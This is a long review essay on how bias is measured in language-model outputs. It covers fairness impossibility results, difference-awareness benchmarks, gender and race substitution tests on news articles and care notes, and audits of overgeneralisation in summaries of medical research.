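An older patient who will stay well is four times as likely to get a false alarm as a younger one, even though a "high risk" flag is equally reliable for both groups. If the model gave false alarms to only 5% of the older patients who stay well, and still missed a fifth of those who return, its flag would be right 94% of the time for older patients and 80% for younger ones. The model also fails demographic parity, because it flags 50% of older patients and 20% of younger ones.

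Chouldechova analysed COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in one Florida county. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, this difference in base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

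Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.8, 80% have the property.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
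- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even satisfying all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

For example, suppose every patient gets a calibrated risk score of 0.8 or 0.2. In one group of 100, 50 patients get 0.8, and in another group of 100, only 10 do. Then 50 people in the first group and 26 in the second will fall ill, and the average scores of those who will fall ill are 0.68 and 0.38. Each score means the same thing in both groups, yet people who will fall ill get much lower scores on average if they belong to the healthier group.

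Both results apply to free text only when somebody uses it as a classification or a risk score, for instance when a program extracts "high risk" from it or an employer reads it and decides whom to interview. A summary of a drug trial has no false positive rate, and the theorems don't rule out a summary that is both accurate and free of stereotypes. The conflict remains when a person makes the judgement, since Kleinberg and colleagues' proof holds for any way of assigning the scores.

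### Identical treatment or warranted difference

Anyone who runs a substitution test has to decide whether the group is relevant to the task. Suppose a drug can harm a foetus. For a man, a model writes "Start the drug at the usual dose", and for a woman, "Start the drug at the usual dose after a pregnancy test". The counterfactual ROUGE-L score for this pair is (2 × 7)/(7 + 11), or about 0.78. If the model leaves out the test, the score rises to the maximum of 1, but the woman is worse off.

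*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 bias benchmarks and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. The paper then introduced eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

Four of the benchmarks are descriptive and test facts, such as whether American law lets a synagogue consider only Reform Jews for executive director. The other four are normative and cover questions that depend on values, such as whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black or more white Americans into a given occupation. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject the values behind these questions and generally advise against averaging the eight results.

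They use two scores. Let A be the number of questions on which a distinction is warranted and the model picks the right group. Let N be the number of all questions on which a distinction is warranted, and W the number of equal-treatment questions on which the model wrongly picks a group. Then

Difference awareness = A / N

Contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model that always answers "both the same" scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever there is a right one, scores 1 for difference awareness but 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores a third on both.

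Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely reached 0.75 on the new scores. Models that did better on a general knowledge test had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. Prompting a model to avoid bias nearly always lowered its difference awareness. After such a prompt, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered instead that neither sex was. Prompting a model to make distinctions raised its difference awareness but lowered its contextual awareness.

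Newer models show the same trade-off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment when they have to make two judgements at once. They had models decide whether the group mattered before answering each question. On the recruitment questions, this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness from 77% to 90%. But it judged that the group mattered in 97% of them, when the correct figure was 50%, and its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. The method seems mainly to have replaced one blanket rule with another for this model. GLM-5.1's overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so the method sometimes improves judgement.

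Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, found the opposite error in an older model, Llama-3-8B, when they asked it only whether group differences mattered to a question. It answered yes for 89% of the prompts, although yes was correct for only 50%. They trained it on another model's explanations, which made its judgements more accurate but some of its explanations worse. For example, it correctly answered that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as director of religious education, but added that Catholics "possess superior moral understanding". A score based only on the yes-or-no answer would count this as an improvement. After more training to repair such explanations, accuracy had risen from 39% at the start to 69%, and 73% fewer explanations had become more harmful.

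There is less evidence on medical summaries. Wang and colleagues' questions are multiple choice, mostly reflect American or Western norms, and leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently. Pan and colleagues tested their trained model on 280 open-ended medical, legal, policy and educational questions, and the share of appropriate responses rose from 40% to 78%. These questions are closer to written analysis, but they don't test whether a model can read a set of studies and report a difference between the sexes only when the studies support one.

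### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

A bank and a doctor can use the same language model, but the bank should usually ignore an applicant's sex, while the doctor may need to know a patient's sex and whether she is pregnant. Anthis and colleagues argue from cases like this that no general-purpose model can be fair across all its uses, which would mean that nobody could certify one as fair in general.

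They find an obstacle in each of the main technical definitions of fairness. Fairness through unawareness, which requires that a model not use sensitive information, fails because ordinary text is full of it. In one of their examples, a woman called Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If "Portugal" is removed, the reader loses the hint that Alice went to Brazil and spoke the language. Group fairness requires a population in which to compare the groups, but a general-purpose model has no fixed population, and a model that is fair in one place may be unfair in another. Removing every association with every sensitive trait would leave the model with little useful information. Even a fair search tool and a fair summariser can form an unfair system when combined.

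The paper's argument is weaker than its title implies. Unlike Kleinberg and colleagues, Anthis and colleagues prove no theorem, and they acknowledge that a new definition of fairness might avoid the obstacles. Their example of the bank and the doctor rules out deleting information about sex from the model, but it does not rule out a model that uses the information for a prescription and ignores it for a loan. They also suggest that models may eventually follow a general instruction to be fair in context, though the difference-awareness results suggest that models do not yet do this reliably.

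The weaker claim, that a good score in one use is weak evidence about other uses, has better support. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write about men and women of two religions. In the worst-affected group, 23% of story continuations contained stereotyped keywords, compared with 4% of personnel memos. An auditor with a 5% limit would therefore pass the model for memos but not for stories.

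Vladimirova and colleagues reply to Anthis and colleagues that standard reporting is more necessary because fairness depends on context. They propose a "Fairness Card" that records, among other things, the prompts, groups, scoring method and treatment of refusals behind any claim that a model is fair. The card standardises what developers disclose without setting a definition of fairness. They concede that a developer could still choose flattering prompts, and that a card does not directly address allocational harm.

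In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose setting duties instead of required outcomes. Companies that supply models would study how their training choices affect fairness and disclose who uses their models. Organisations that build products with the models would test them before and after release and disclose how people use them. To show why requiring a fixed outcome is risky, they give the example of a model trained to avoid racist language, which might be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home. They also warn that collecting data on users' identities can endanger some users, such as noncitizens.

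Both replies accept that fairness depends on the use and discuss what developers should do about it, so neither refutes the main argument. A research summariser is in a better position than a general chatbot because its developer can name the readers, the documents and the likely decisions. The argument does not rule out testing a model for that one use.

### Fair equality of chances

Most of these disputes turn on which differences between people may justify a difference in treatment. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, propose that every measure should state its answer. They build on fair equality of chances, a principle from political philosophy which holds that people with the same relevant claim to a benefit should have the same prospects of getting it. In symbols, a system satisfies the principle if

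F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for every d and every pair s and s′. Here b is the benefit or harm that a person receives, and F is its distribution. The morally arbitrary factors, s and s′, are traits that should make no difference in this context. The morally decisive factors, d, are those that can justify a difference, such as need, rights or merit.

For the drug that can harm a foetus, let b be whether the summary of a patient's notes includes a warning, s the patient's race, and d whether the patient is pregnant. The principle is satisfied if the warning appears for 90% of pregnant patients and 5% of the others in every racial group. It is violated if the warning appears for 90% of pregnant white patients and 70% of pregnant Black patients. Both patterns would fail a test that required identical summaries for everyone.

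Several of the earlier definitions are special cases of this formula. If b is getting a job interview and nothing counts as decisive, the formula becomes demographic parity. If being qualified is decisive, it requires equal selection rates among the qualified, which is equal opportunity, and also among the unqualified. Together, these two requirements mean equal error rates, so Chouldechova's identity still applies. The framework makes the choice between definitions explicit but doesn't remove the conflict.

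Truong and colleagues used the framework to examine three published measures of stereotyping. One counts words that distinguish descriptions of a marginalised group from those of a dominant group, one compares sentiment after a substitution, and one averages emotion ratings for the words in a text. All three are based on the assumption that there are no morally decisive factors, so any difference counts as unfair. But a story about a janitor's day might be gloomier than one about an office worker's because the pay and hours are worse. Truong and colleagues consider this a threat to validity, since the score could rise without any unfairness.

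Deciding what belongs in d is the hard part. Truong and colleagues note that a factor can look legitimate and still track an arbitrary one. For example, better service for paying subscribers may seem fair, but it can shut out people with low incomes. Truong and colleagues recommend working with the affected communities and writing down the reasons for each choice, but they do not claim to settle the moral disagreements. The formula is also hard to apply in practice because it requires b, the benefit or harm that each person receives, and most of the measures in use record only features of the text.

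## Experiments that change only the person's group

Women in a set of documents usually differ from the men in more than their sex. They may have different jobs and illnesses, and they appear in different kinds of news stories. Any of these differences could explain why a model summarises the two groups differently. A substitution test removes these differences by changing only the person's group.

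### How to run a substitution test

1. Choose documents in which the group should not matter. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of models that rank emergency patients by urgency, leaves out pregnancy and prostate complaints because nobody could swap the patient's sex and still have a plausible case.

2. Write the second version. For example, "Mrs Smith cannot manage her stairs" becomes "Mr Smith cannot manage his stairs". A program can do this with a list of word pairs, but "her" sometimes becomes "him" and sometimes "his", and a swap of "black" and "white" must leave the White House alone. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes rules of this kind, which do not change names. A language model can swap names too, but it may make other changes at the same time.

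3. Check that nothing else changed, for instance by comparing the number of sentences and words.

4. Have the model summarise each version several times. The repeats show how much the summaries vary when the group stays the same.

5. Compare the two sets of summaries, and check whether they differ by more than the repeats do.

Both versions contain the same facts, so any slant in the original document is in both. A consistent difference between the summaries must come from how the model responded to the edit. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, a 2026 experiment with paired cases, notes that the design cannot show why the model responded.

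### Why correcting for the source is not enough

A method that takes less work is to keep the original documents and use the shares in the source as the reference distribution. Steen and Markert tried this on summarisers they had written themselves, so they knew each one's bias. They used two collections of news articles, XSum and CNN/DM. In CNN/DM, 62% of the gendered words were male. Articles with mostly male words were more often about sport, and those with mostly female words were more often about family. In CNN/DM, 14% of the gendered words in articles on sport were female, compared with 49% in articles on family.

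The first program picked three sentences at random, and the second took the first three. The third took six sentences from articles on sport, one from articles on family and three from the rest, regardless of gender. The fourth was deliberately sexist: it picked the three sentences with the most male words from articles on sport, the three with the most female words from articles on family, and sentences at random from the rest. The table gives the word-count distance for each program, where 0 means no bias.

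| Program | Equal shares, CNN/DM | Equal shares, XSum | Source shares, CNN/DM | Source shares, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| First three sentences | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Length by topic | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Sexist | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The sexist program looked the least biased in both collections when measured against equal shares of male and female words. Sport articles had few female words for it to drop, while its summaries of family articles gained many, so the total moved towards an even split.

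Using the source shares correctly showed no bias in the first two programs. But the program that ignored gender still scored worse than the sexist one, because it wrote more about sport, and the people in sport articles are mostly men. Researchers could also correct for topic, but only for the topics they thought of in advance. For the same reason, Steen and Markert decided against selecting a balanced set of existing articles.

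### Gender swaps in news articles

Steen and Markert instead edited 683 newswire articles in which human annotators had marked every person and the pronouns referring to them. They replaced first names, pronouns and titles but kept surnames. They made 20 versions of each article with equal numbers of men and women, and another 20 in which everyone had the same gender. *HALF* (2025), a benchmark that weights bias by the harm it could do, reuses the articles with one male and one female version of each.

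The seven summarisers are now outdated. Four were versions of BART and Pegasus, two of each, trained specifically to summarise news. The other three were different sizes of Llama 2, a chat model from 2023.

None of the seven models clearly favoured men or women in the people their summaries mentioned. The inclusion score, which compares the odds that a man and a woman in the article appear in the summary, was between 0.00 and 0.04. The 95% confidence intervals reached 0.11 at most, so the odds could still differ by about a tenth for the model with the least certain estimate.

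A score near zero could also mean that the measure is insensitive. To check this, Steen and Markert told the 13-billion-parameter Llama to focus particularly on the women in the text. Its inclusion score rose from 0.04 to 0.71, and its word-count distance from 0.07 to 0.42. The measures can therefore detect a strong bias, but they may miss a subtle one.

Most of the people the models invented were men, with shares ranging from 81% to 94% (a distance of 0.31 to 0.44 from an even split). Steen and Markert found these people by looking for names in each summary that did not match anyone in the article. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns in a matching Wikipedia article or, failing that, from census data on names.

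Many of the hallucinated people were politicians from the time of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. The experiment probably caused some of these errors. If an edit turned Mikhail Gorbachev into Linda Gorbachev, a model might change the name back to Mikhail, and the measure would count a hallucinated man. However, changing the surnames as well had only a limited effect on the score. BART and Pegasus also credited articles to journalists who had not written them. The version of BART trained on XSum named one BBC contributor, Farai Sevenzo, 352 times.

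The score doesn't account for how often a model invents people, so a model that invents more of them can still score better. The XSum version of BART invented 1,677 people whose gender Steen and Markert could identify and scored 0.37, while the largest Llama invented 285 and scored 0.41 (lower is better).

The summaries also differed in ways that neither measure covers. BART scored 0.21 to 0.24 on distinguishability, equivalent to guessing the gender in the source correctly about 61% of the time, and the Llama models scored 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-3.5 rated the summaries of the male and female versions as about equally relevant, so a difference in quality does not seem to explain these results.

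Steen and Markert found a more specific problem by reading the BART summaries that were easiest to tell apart. The XSum model wrote "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times about women appointed to powerful positions, but "first man" only once and "first female's" counterpart, "first male", never. In one case it called Melissa Levin her company's first female executive, which the article did not say. This was rare among the 6,830 all-female versions, but each case added an unsupported claim and presented a woman in power as an exception.

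Steen and Markert also swapped names typical of Black and white Americans. Six models had inclusion scores of 0.04 or less. The XSum version of BART scored 0.17, in favour of people with names typical of Black Americans.

The low inclusion scores may not hold for research summaries. News articles usually put the most important facts first, so a model can select the right content by drawing on the opening. Steen and Markert warn that bias could be greater when content is harder to select, as when a model summarises several documents.

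### Summaries of care notes

Social workers in London write a short portrait of each older person whose care needs they assess, and these records partly determine the person's care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether gender affects how a model summarizes these portraits. Rickman dropped portraits that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, had Llama 3 write a gender-swapped version of each remaining one, and discarded pairs whose sentence or word counts did not match, which left 617 pairs.

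Llama 3, Google's Gemma, BART and T5 summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Gemma were small models from 2024, and BART and T5 were from 2019.

Rickman first ran three sentiment classifiers on the paired notes. One gave different scores to notes that differed only in the person's gender, so Rickman dropped it. The other two passed this check, but their scores for the summaries were barely correlated (0.09).

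Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure, BART and T5 showed a few, and Gemma showed the most. Both classifiers rated Gemma's summaries about women as slightly more positive, by 0.007 and 0.042 on scales from 0 to 1. This seems to be because those summaries mentioned illness less, so the higher scores are not clear evidence of an advantage for women. Gemma used 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men, although the paired notes for men and women contained the same number of each.

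Some individual words differed much more:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The word "text" is so common because Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing the man. In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that the man had been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but that the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another pair, it described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent "despite her limitations".

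Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a term did not appear in the source, 11 of them about women. The differences in Gemma's summaries were therefore mainly omissions, and a check for unsupported statements would have missed most of them.

The evidence that this model treated men and women differently is strong. The theme counts are somewhat weaker evidence than the word counts, because the test on themes treated every word as independent even though each note produced six summaries per model. For individual words, Rickman also required a significant result from a regression that accounted for which note each summary came from.

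Rickman argues that care managers who read such summaries might give women less care or act more slowly. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, because no care managers read the summaries.

*A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) adapts Rickman's method to hospital discharge summaries. It uses artificial patient records, so it avoids the privacy rules that limited Rickman to models small enough to run on a secure computer.

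### The group or the wording

Any edit to a question can change a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. The difference is not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure is not evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

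Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of every swap with that of a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they reran an earlier medical triage experiment this way, none of its gender edits had a significant effect. Repeating the original prompt was not a sufficient control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded the variation between repeats, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

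The method can still detect a real bias. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person from a man to a woman consistently shifted the model towards "nurse", though the shift was too small to change many answers. They acknowledge that a paraphrase can alter the meaning of a clinical text, which would make a real effect of gender harder to detect.

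This criticism applies most directly to scores that ignore direction, such as the share of answers that change or the similarity of two outputs. It is a weaker objection to Rickman's word counts, because random variation should raise the count of "text" for men about as often as for women, so it can hardly explain a difference of 5,042 to 2,726. The word "Mrs", rather than any concept of gender, may have changed Gemma's output, but real notes about women contain such words too, so the practical effect would be similar.

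*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which four models wrote nearly a million summaries of artificial résumés under names that signalled eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one on how well the applicant suited the job. For comparison, the models also summarised each résumé twice under the same name.

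The factual sentences hardly varied with the name, and average sentiment differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the evaluative sentence, large differences in wording were more common between names than between repeats with the same name for the three open models, and about equally common for GPT-4o mini. When a new name produced a large change, repeating the summary under the old name also produced one 72% to 88% of the time.

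Nghiem and colleagues then had two models rate the applicants from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the same résumé under the eight names differed by two points or more in 14.0% of cases when it was given only the evaluative sentence, 5.9% when it was given the full summary, and 5.4% when it was given the résumé itself. This suggests that the factual sentences in the summary removed most of the instability. No group did consistently better or worse, so comparing group averages would not have revealed this instability.

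Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, found a similar contrast between summaries and direct decisions. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o requests such as loan and visa applications, and varied the applicant's age, gender and background. Both models favoured some groups when asked to approve or refuse the requests. In Dutch, GPT-4o was 19 percentage points more likely to approve an African-American applicant than a European-American one on the ten requests where its answer was not almost certain.

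Huijzer and Chen then had the models summarise the requests, removed the words that revealed the group, and asked for a decision based on the summary. Almost all the differences disappeared. The only significant result concerned age in GPT-3.5's English summaries, and Huijzer and Chen say it could be due to chance. But the requests averaged only 120 words, which left the models little to omit. Also, a real reader would often know the applicant's group.

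Every summariser in these experiments dates from 2024 or earlier. The results show what kinds of bias can occur, but newer models need to be tested separately.

### Life stories with and without a label

Psychologists interview people at length to study how they make sense of their lives, and a model could help find themes in hundreds of transcripts. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described their lives as the chapters of a book. The models summarised each interview and listed the person's core values, five times from the transcript alone and five times after a sentence that gave the person's race and gender.

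The score for a value is the share of people in a group for whom the value appears in at least one summary with the label, minus the same share for summaries without the label. If "growth" appears for 12 of 20 Black men without the label and for 8 with it, the score is 8/20 − 12/20 = −0.20.

With the label, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness, growth or personal growth as a value of Black men. One model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women, and another listed perseverance less often for Black women. Subbiah and colleagues report results for 240 combinations of 20 values, four groups and three models, and about a dozen of these would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The result for Black men is therefore the most convincing, because it appeared in all three models.

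This is not quite a substitution test, because the label always gave the person's real group. No model summarised a Black man's interview labelled "white man", so the result could depend on the combination of the label and what these men said. Adding a neutral sentence might also have changed some of the values, and Yang and colleagues use such a sentence as a control.

Subbiah and colleagues also compared the unlabelled summaries with the interviews. This comparison is weaker evidence of bias because the groups had told different stories. With two of the models, for example, summaries of white men's interviews stayed closer in meaning to the original than summaries of some other groups' interviews. That could reflect bias, or differences in what the groups talked about or how they spoke.

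Three psychology students who knew the interviews rated the summaries of eight interviews. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries about Black people, and more gender stereotypes in summaries about men than in those about women. The sample had only two people for each combination of race and gender, which is too few to show how common such stereotypes are.

Their comments are more informative. One summary left out a woman's account of being molested as a child, and summaries of another interview consistently omitted a brother's death. A Black interviewee described growing up with few positive encounters with white people, and the summary called this "hatred for white people". A substitution test would miss such an omission or distortion if it occurred in both versions.

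### What a swap cannot test

A substitution test begins with a finished document, so it can't detect bias in what people wrote or whom they wrote about. If a social worker recorded less about a woman's pain than about a man's, changing the woman to a man in the notes wouldn't restore the missing details. The summaries of the two versions could be identical and still understate the woman's needs.

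Most tests signal the group only through names, pronouns, titles or an explicit label. Real documents can also signal it through dialect, places, schools and gaps in employment. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a 2024 study that compared answers to users with different names, acknowledges that other information about users probably matters. Because a name carries several signals, *EQUITRIAGE* includes one test that changes the gender but keeps the name, and another that replaces the name with one associated with the same race and gender.

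Tests with only a male and a female version also miss what happens when the source gives no gender. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts. The models rarely changed a gender that the pronouns made explicit. But when the text used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she" according to stereotype, such as "she" for a nurse. The rewrites were in a journalistic or humorous style, so the rate in summaries may differ.

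Some edits produce documents that nobody would write, such as news reports that give famous politicians the wrong names. Researchers can leave out the worst cases, but this removes the documents in which gender matters most. Rickman's results, for example, do not cover women whose notes mention domestic violence or a mastectomy.

Changing only the person's group is of limited use for testing summaries of medical research in particular. A summary should stay the same when the name of the study's author changes, but a trial in 400 men and a trial in 400 women are different trials, and a good summary should say which one it describes. Checking whether a model reports the participants correctly requires comparing its summary with the study.

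## Audits that compare research summaries with the studies

Some doctors already get research news from a language model. *Trial Files* (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a newsletter in which a model summarises the abstracts of new trials in general internal medicine. Readers probably won't check many of the summaries, because the newsletter is meant to save them from reading the trials.

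In an audit, researchers have models summarise real studies and then systematically score the differences between each summary and its source. An audit can detect a summary that misreports who took part in a trial. Unlike a substitution test, it can't show that a person's group caused a difference, because it has no second version of each study with only the group changed.

Two audits describe their scoring in enough detail to analyze. One scores how broad a summary's claims are, and the other scores whether a summary keeps the patients' ages.

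### Three markers of a broad claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 covered 100 full articles reporting clinical studies.

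A text counted as "generalised" if its statement of the results had at least one of three markers:

- A generic claim, which describes a whole category in the present tense without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- The present tense, such as "lowers the risk" where the study found that something lowered the risk.
- Advice, such as a recommendation to use a therapy, where the source might only describe how patients responded to it.

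Peters and Chin-Yee had two experts code the texts. A third coder, the only one the paper describes as blind to which texts came from models, coded 100 of them. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so other people can apply the markers consistently.

The models' summaries of the 100 full articles were also compared with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest in which specialists summarise research for other doctors. The odds of containing a marker were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles.

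The odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds rather than shares of summaries, so the paper's description of it as "nearly five times more likely" can overstate the difference. If 40% of the specialists' summaries contained a marker, this ratio would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice the share.

The results also vary widely between models. The paper's coefficients convert to odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through a programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of article summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo or from ChatGPT running on it, so the pooled figure of 4.85 mostly describes a model that was already old in 2025. The human summaries used for comparison were also limited to experts writing for experts. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers and marketing departments have stronger reasons to exaggerate.

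### Differences between models and prompts

All ten models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts. The table shows how many texts had at least one marker. A dash means the paper reports no result.

| Text | Plain request | "Step by step" | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
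| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The paper reports that six of the ten models wrote significantly broader conclusions than those in the abstracts. One of the six, ChatGPT-4.5, has a p-value of 0.047, which is above the paper's corrected threshold of 0.025 for this analysis, so five is the safer count. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts.

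Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. This mostly holds within each family. The count rose from 51 to 89 for LLaMA and from 19 to 40 for Claude. For the GPT models, it rose from 34 to 65, then fell to 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the trend is weak evidence about current ones.

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a marker to 1.90 times those with a plain request (interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count nearly doubled, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of an elephant, which tends to make them think of one, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this explanation. Telling models to work step by step had no significant overall effect.

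Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, had a larger effect. The odds of a marker were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Only 400 of the summaries used a temperature of 0, and many chat interfaces don't let users change the setting.

### What the net count hides

The paper's main score for each model is a net count:

Net count = summaries with a marker − originals with a marker

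This equals the number of summaries that are broader than their source minus the number that are narrower. If a model makes both errors equally often, they cancel out.

Broader and narrower summaries cancel out in the net count, most clearly for Claude 2. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 contained a marker, compared with 105 of Claude 2's summaries. The net count is therefore −3, which the paper lists as 0. But Claude 2 changed the scope of 23 conclusions, making 10 broader and 13 narrower. LLaMA 2's net count of 26 combines 43 broader summaries with 17 narrower ones.

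The rate also depends on the denominator, because an abstract that already contains a marker can't become broader by this measure. Claude 2's 10 broader summaries are 5% of all 200, but 11% of the 92 that could have become broader. For LLaMA 3.3 on the medical abstracts, the figure rises from 71% of all summaries to 89% of the 80 whose abstracts had no marker. Peters and Chin-Yee print the counts in both directions, so readers can calculate these rates, which they couldn't do from a single figure for each model.

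### One marker may do most of the work

The three markers overlap, because a generic claim is by definition in the present tense and advice usually is too. The paper reports results for eight combinations of model and prompt for the four older models. In all eight, the number of summaries that became broader equals the number that changed from the past to the present tense. At least for these models, the overall score gives the same result as a count of tense changes.

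A minor change of tense and a more serious change can each count as one overgeneralisation. One source reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers in adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "is associated" and kept the adults with obesity. Another source said that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 made the more serious change, calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and leaving out the doses and the duration.

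Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. This would lower the score almost by definition, but a model could follow the instruction and still omit the dose, the duration and the patients studied.

### Broader than the source, or broader than the evidence

Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary only with its source and did not test whether any of the broad claims were warranted. They argue that someone who asks for a summary wants the source's conclusions, so any change in scope is an error.

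Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that whether a summary is mistaken depends on its purpose. This seems right, and Peters and Chin-Yee partly concede it. They accept that evidence can justify a broad claim, and that the public wants to know what a result means now, not only what happened in one sample. For example, telling a patient that a vaccine worked in 2019 doesn't answer whether it works now. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of how closely a summary follows the study, but a weaker measure of whether the summary is wrong.

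The source's own claims can also be too broad. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in research evaluating AI generalise from the particular model tested to "AI" as a class. A summary that copied such a claim would get a perfect score under Peters and Chin-Yee's method, and one that corrected it would count as too narrow. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a method that could detect the problem. It takes claims from a paper's abstract and introduction, finds the evidence for them in the same paper, and scores how far the wording exceeds that evidence.

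An audit's result can also depend on which part of the paper the summary is compared with. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The test used one model and a small set of journals. If the pattern is general, a summary could match the abstract exactly and still present the result more strongly than the full paper does.

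### Evidence on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-marker test on models released in 2026. The closest work is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* by Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), which does address warrant. They studied reports in which a model draws conclusions, with citations, from sources it has searched for and read. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence allows.

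One audit method extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, one language model searches the cited documents for support and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts it. The method sorts both sets of evidence by topic, and a judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading.

One report concluded that a newer design for image generators looked more promising than the one behind Stable Diffusion, citing the paper on Emu3, a model with the newer design. In that paper, people preferred Emu3's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model, but Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test. A check for supporting evidence would pass the report's conclusion because the preference result supports it.

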